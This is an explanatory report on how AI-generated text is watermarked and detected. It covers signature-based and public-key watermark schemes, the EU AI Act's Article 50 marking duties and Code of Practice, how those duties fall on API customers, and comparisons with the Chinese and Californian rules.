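Receipts are separate from the article, but a watermark is part of its words. If Anthropic published the secret key for its current watermark, anyone could check a text, but anyone could also add Claude's mark to a text that Claude never wrote. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, avoid this by hiding a digital signature in the text. The provider keeps the private signing key and publishes only the key for checking:

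1. The model writes an opening block of tokens as usual.
2. The software hashes that block and signs the hash. It adds extra bits for error correction and scrambles the result so that it looks random.
3. The software hides one bit in each of the following blocks. It keeps sampling tokens until the block's hash gives the right bit, which takes two tries on average if the model has enough choice.
4. A checker hashes the opening block, reads one bit from each later block, and tests the recovered signature with the public key.

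The newspaper could run this check on its own computer without showing the article to the provider. A court could check whether a harmful text came from an accused provider without having to ask that provider. But anyone trying to remove the mark could also use the public key to check whether their edits had worked.

The signature also needs a lot of text. If it has 400 bits after error correction and each bit takes a block of five tokens, the mark takes 2,000 tokens. Error correction can repair some damaged blocks, but a changed word in the opening block gives the checker the wrong hash, and an added word can shift all the blocks after it.

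*DHMARK* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a public check that tolerates more editing. The provider signs a short code, 32 bits by default, and lists it in a public registry. As the model writes, the software favors tokens that count as evidence for that code. A checker adds up the evidence in a text and compares the result with the codes in the registry, so the check doesn't depend on any single word. In tests with 30 prompts per setting, at least 29 of 30 marked texts passed after each of eight kinds of alteration, including cutting, word substitution and pasting into other text. No unmarked text passed, but with only 30 texts, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 10%.

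DHMark gives up some protection against forgery in return. Forgers can't add a new code to the registry, because they can't sign it. But Fu and colleagues acknowledge that if anyone can compute the votes, an attacker may be able to write text that matches a code already listed. A copied passage also keeps its votes, so a match doesn't show that the rest of the document is genuine. A provider could register a separate code for each call so that a match would identify the call, but checking a text against more codes would produce more chance matches.

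### Following one reply

The table shows what happens if the agency gets the article from an API and pastes it into an email to the newspaper.

| Evidence | Who can check it | After pasting | What it shows about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved reply and invoice | Nobody, without the provider's help | The agency can still show them | Nothing reliable |
| Transcript proof | Anyone who trusts the notary | Still matches the words; the agency must send it separately | The name that the server sent |
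| Signed reply | Anyone with the provider's public key | Still matches the words; the agency must send it separately | The name that the provider signed, if the signature covers it |
| Searchable log | The provider and anyone it lets search | Still finds the text, even paraphrased if the search is by meaning | The model recorded in the log |
| Content Credentials | Anyone | Lost | That the named provider's model processed the file |
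| Attested receipt | Anyone who trusts the chip maker and can assess the software | Still matches the words; the agency must send it separately | The software and weights, if the evidence covers the model's own server |
| Public-key watermark | Anyone with the public key | Stays in the words, but editing can remove it | That the text carries the provider's mark |

Claude's watermark doesn't identify individual calls, so an agency that wants to prove an article came from a particular call needs a transcript proof. It would have to plan ahead, call Anthropic's API directly instead of through a relay, and agree with the newspaper on a notary. If an open model is good enough, the agency could instead buy attested replies and save each receipt the same day.

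The newspaper can still use a transcript proof or receipt after the agency has edited the article, if the agency also hands over the original reply. The newspaper can then compare the two versions word by word to see exactly what the agency changed, which a watermark score can't show.

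## What the law requires providers and API customers to make checkable

Transcript proofs and receipts help only if the agency decides in advance to collect them. Whether or not the agency cooperates, Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems for generating text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company that watermarks its text but gives nobody the means to detect the watermark has not complied.

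The duty covers only whether AI produced a text. It doesn't oblige a company to show which model wrote the text or which API call returned it, and the Guidelines advise against processing information about a text's creator when marking or detecting it. So even full compliance wouldn't prove the agency's claim that a particular call to Claude produced its article.

### How good the mark has to be

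The Act requires marking and detection to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. In the Guidelines, a method is effective if people can use it to recognize AI content, and reliable if it is accurate on unaltered content. A robust method still works after common edits and deliberate attacks, and an interoperable one works across different companies' systems. The Guidelines set no minimum detection rate or maximum false positive rate.

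Companies have to meet these requirements only as far as is technically feasible, considering the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. They needn't invent a method or adopt an experimental one. But feasibility is an objective test, so a small company can't use a lack of staff as an excuse for not adopting a method others already use. The Guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

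### Text that needs no mark

The Act exempts systems to the extent that they assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied. The Guidelines also exclude some kinds of output altogether.

| Text | Must it carry a mark? |
|---|---|
| Article written from a prompt | Yes |
| Summary of a document | Yes |
| Rewrite that changes style, structure and meaning | Yes |
| Correction of grammar and spelling, minor polishing | No |
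| Translation | No |
| Source code, including its comments | No |
| Single words and image captions | No |
| Messages between AI agents that no person sees | No |

A business can also leave internal technical documents unmarked if only a limited group of its own or its supplier's staff will read them and it has safeguards against the documents leaving the company. A newspaper feature wouldn't qualify.

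Claude's watermark also appears in translations, which the law doesn't require providers to mark. A positive result from Anthropic's detector therefore doesn't show that the text is AI-generated in the legal sense.

### What happened on December 2

Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026. An amendment, the AI Omnibus, gave providers of systems on the EU market before that date until December 2 to comply with the marking and detection duty. As Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) explains, newer systems had to comply from the outset. Nobody has to add marks to text generated before August 2.

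The transition ended on schedule, as Jarovsky confirmed that day in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), but the technical standards were not ready. The EU was still working on common marking standards and the details of interoperable detection, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026).

Authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two, so a company with a turnover of €2 million can be fined at most €60,000. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as the ChatGPT app. National authorities supervise most others, and many countries were slow to prepare. The business journalist 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that by March only eight member states had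 told the Commission which body would serve as their contact point. Poland's AI office, which 凤凰网科技 describes as the first national enforcement body to be fully set up, opened on October 28.

Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to these authorities. If a newspaper finds that long articles from an AI writing tool never carry a detectable mark, it can ask the responsible authority to investigate, even though the newspaper can't inspect the tool itself.

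### What the Code of Practice adds for text

The Act leaves most technical details to a voluntary code, which the Commission published in June 2026. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), written by six independent experts, sets out what signatories must do. More than 180 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft are among the companies that agreed to it, according to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*.

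A company can legally refuse to sign the Code, but signing makes compliance easier to demonstrate. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed the Code as adequate for that purpose. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, a company that doesn't sign may have to compare its own measures with the Code's point by point and can expect more requests for information.

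For text, signatories must do the following:

- **Plain text:** Add a watermark to any text longer than 200 tokens. Shorter text needs none, though the drafters expect this limit to fall as methods improve.
- **Text in a file:** Add both a watermark and digitally signed metadata to formats that can hold metadata, such as PDF and Word.
- **Detection:** Offer a free way to check for each type of mark. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users a reasonable fee if its detector is expensive to run.
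- **Privacy:** Delete submitted texts immediately after the check.
- **Continuity:** Replace a detector only with one that works at least as well and still reads the old marks. A company that closes must hand its detector to the authorities.

Logging is optional and isn't sufficient by itself. "Forensic" detectors, which look for signs of AI writing without relying on a watermark, are also optional. Bontcheva and colleagues considered these detectors too immature to meet the legal requirements, though the best commercial classifiers now make very few errors on unedited text.

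The 200-token limit is low because detectors often miss current watermarks in texts of that length. The Code states that watermarks may be less reliable in shorter texts, and for that reason it lets signatories restrict their plain-text detectors to verified experts with a legitimate need.

The Code's list of such experts includes media and fact-checkers, along with regulators, police, researchers, educational institutions and civil society groups. All of them are entitled to free access with no limit on the number of requests. If OpenAI rejected the newspaper's application, the newspaper could cite this commitment.

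Signatories must also provide, on request, a digitally signed copy of the detector's result with a hash of the text, the time and the name of the detection service. If a freelancer disputed an accusation, the newspaper could use this copy to prove which text it submitted and when. But the signed copy doesn't have to include the score, the threshold or the false positive rate.

Signatories must measure their error rates on texts of different lengths and subjects, and keep records of their testing. They must show these records to the authorities on reasoned request, but the Code doesn't require them to publish the figures. Anthropic could therefore follow the Code without giving the newspaper the detection rate it needs to interpret a miss.

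### Finding the right detector

A newspaper that doesn't know which model wrote an article may have to try every provider's detector. Signatories must make this easier by February 2, 2027, in at least one of four ways:

| Option | How the newspaper would check an article | Likely difficulty with text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard access method | Its software sends the article to the relevant detectors through a common API | It may have to query many detectors |
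| Public signpost | It reads an open mark in the text that names the right detector | The signpost competes with the watermark for the same few word choices, and anyone who can read it can try to remove it |
| Shared detector | It submits the article to one service run by several signatories | The service covers only its members |
| Another comparable solution | Depends on the design | Depends on the design |

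According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the final Code is stricter about interoperability than the earlier drafts but no longer requires a publicly readable watermark in images, audio and video.

Using many detectors also produces more false positives. Suppose the newspaper's software checks every article with 20 detectors, each with the rates OpenAI published for 200-token passages (80% detection and 1% false positives). If their errors are independent, at least one detector will flag about 18% of unmarked articles, compared with 1% for a single detector. If 100 of 1,000 articles carry a mark, about a third of the flagged articles will be marked, compared with 90% for a single detector. To keep the overall false positive rate at 1%, each detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.05%. By the same rough calculation as for short texts, that would cut its detection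 rate from 80% to about 45%. A signpost would avoid the problem by directing the newspaper to one detector.

Puccetti's study for the Commission compared five methods of marking and detecting text and found that none meets all the legal requirements, partly because pasting removes metadata and heavy editing removes watermarks. It proposes both a decentralised verifier and the central service described earlier, which resembles the Code's shared detector. The central service would be simple to use, but users would have to trust its operator with unpublished articles. A decentralised verifier wouldn't require one operator to see everything, but it would still need common rules for finding detectors and interpreting their results.

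### A writing tool built on a hosted model

Suppose a firm in Lisbon sells a tool that drafts press releases. The tool sends a user's notes to a hosted model, tidies the reply and displays it under the firm's brand. Article 50 applies to AI systems, the products people use, rather than to the models inside them. The firm is therefore the legal "provider" and must make sure the press releases carry a detectable mark. The company that runs the model has the same duty for its own products, such as its chatbot, but the European Commission only encourages it to mark text for firms that build on its model.

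The firm can rely on the model provider's watermark, detector and test results, but it remains responsible if they are inadequate. It also has to check that readers of its press releases, or at least the experts on the Code's list, can use the detector.

The boundary between a system and a model is less clear when a customer builds little on top of an API. The Guidelines also count a company as the provider if it sells a generative application that other businesses can fit into their existing processes without modification. If the content agency only connects its publishing software to a hosted model, it could argue that it bought a finished system and that the model's provider must mark the text. The duty may fall on the agency if it builds its own drafting tool for internal use.

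**If the model marks its text by default**, as Claude does, the firm has little to do at first. It should confirm that its model is on Anthropic's list and, for the six older models, not change the sampling settings. The firm's own launch date determines whether it could use the transition period. If it launched its tool in September on Claude Haiku 4.5, its duty began immediately, even if Anthropic had not yet added the watermark to that model.

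If marking is optional, as on OpenAI's API, the firm has to turn it on. A firm that chose a model with this option and left it off could hardly argue that marking was technically infeasible. The firm should record the setting and the date. 高 reports that Morgan Lewis also advises businesses that use someone else's AI system to ask how it marks its output and whether its provider relied on the transition.

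If the model doesn't mark its output, the firm can switch to one that does, buy a marking service, or add its own watermark by choosing among candidate outputs or rewriting the text. A firm that adds its own watermark also has to offer a detector for it. For a small firm, doing both could cost more than switching models.

The firm might argue that watermarking isn't feasible because it can't control the model's sampling. The Guidelines take the "specific technical architecture" and the cost into account, which supports this argument. But finished text can also be marked, and the firm chose its architecture when it chose the model. The argument is probably strongest for a tool that depends on one specialised model, where no alternative model marks its output.

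If the firm's own editing weakens the mark, the firm can't rely on the model's original reply having been marked. For example, little of Claude's watermark would remain if a cheaper, unmarked model rewrote the draft in the client's house style. The firm could have the marked model write last, or limit the final step to formatting.

Signatories must test their marks under realistic conditions, both before launch and regularly afterwards. The firm should therefore test finished press releases as well as raw replies. If the detector finds the watermark in 160 of 200 raw replies but only 120 of 200 finished texts, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The firm would need access to the detector, which Anthropic offers to selected enterprises for this kind of check.

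Under the Code, a mark should also withstand later changes by users, including word substitution, paraphrasing and translation into another language and back, as far as is technically feasible. Current watermarks fall far short of this, so the provision's effect depends largely on how authorities interpret "technically feasible".

### Anthropic's default and OpenAI's switch

Both companies' approaches appear compatible with the Guidelines where a customer builds its own product, because the legal duty then falls on the customer. Anthropic's default protects firms that forget to mark their output or don't know they have to. It also watermarks code, translations and text for customers outside the EU, and those customers can't turn it off.

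OpenAI leaves the decision to the customer, who knows where the text will go and whether an exemption applies. But this means a verifier can't tell why a text is unmarked. A New York firm may lawfully have left the switch off for its American clients, or the Lisbon firm may have left it off by mistake. Even if the New York firm's text later turns up in Europe, the firm hasn't necessarily broken the law, because the European Commission says that incidental and unforeseeable use in the EU isn't enough by itself to bring a foreign provider under the Act.

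### What the agency and the newspaper have to disclose

Article 50(4) places a separate duty on "deployers", organisations and people who use AI professionally. If they publish AI-generated text to inform the public on a matter of public interest, they have to disclose that AI generated it. This duty has applied since August 2, with no transition period. It doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

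Most newspapers would meet this exception through ordinary editing. The Code asks signatories to identify the person with editorial responsibility and document how they review AI text, but Freshfields notes that they don't have to record each review. A reader therefore can't conclude from a missing label that no AI was involved, and an outsider may find no record that an editor read a particular article closely.

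### China and California

China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on September 1, 2025, almost a year before the EU's rules. They rely mainly on visible labels. A service that generates text must place a notice at the start, the end or another suitable point, or display one prominently nearby. It must also put a hidden label in file metadata, with the provider's name or code and a number identifying the content. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them.

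Online platforms in China must check uploaded content for the hidden label and tell readers what they find. A user can ask for text without the visible notice if they accept responsibility for labelling it, but the service must then record who received it and keep that record for at least six months. An investigator with legal powers could use that record, but a newspaper couldn't.

California's AI Transparency Act applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users, and a later amendment moved its start to August 2, 2026. It requires providers to offer a free public detection tool and to embed hidden information about the provider, the system and the time of creation, but only for images, video and audio. It treats API customers more strictly than the EU does. A provider that licenses its system must contractually require the customer to preserve the system's ability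 to add the hidden information, and must revoke the license within 96 hours of learning that the customer has removed that ability.

| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers text | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mark on plain text | Watermark, under the Code | Visible notice | None |
| Mark in text files | Watermark and signed metadata, under the Code | Visible notice and metadata | None |
| Detector for outsiders | Required, but signatories may restrict it for plain text | Not required | Free and public, but not for text |
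| If the agency pastes the text into an email | The watermark stays | The notice stays unless the agency deletes it | Nothing to check |

An honest agency's article may be easiest to check under the Chinese rules, because the newspaper can read the notice. But an agency that wants to hide its use of AI can delete the notice in seconds, and in that case a watermark would be more useful to the newspaper.

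### Open or restricted detectors

Article 50(2) exists to help everyone who might encounter AI content, but most of these people can't currently check text, which is the strongest argument for open detectors. A freelancer accused of using Claude, for example, can't run the test that the newspaper ran. The Code also doesn't require companies to publish error rates, and open access would let researchers measure them without the provider's permission.

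The companies' reasons for restricting access are still good. Even a 1% false positive rate would produce 10,000 wrong flags if teachers submitted a million unwatermarked essays. Someone with many accounts could also get around the rate limits meant to stop people from using the detector to remove a watermark.

The European Commission eventually wants a more open system, with standard detectors that anyone can ideally run on their own device. Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's current watermarks aren't suited to this, because a detector on the newspaper's computer would need the secret key. A public-key watermark would avoid this, but the signature scheme described earlier could need texts ten times as long as the Code's 200-token limit.

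Restricting detectors is therefore reasonable for now. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* allows it only until more reliable methods become standard, and the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years. The restriction does leave accused writers dependent on people with detector access. A newspaper with access could reduce this unfairness by testing any drafts that a freelancer submits in their own defence and giving the freelancer the signed results.
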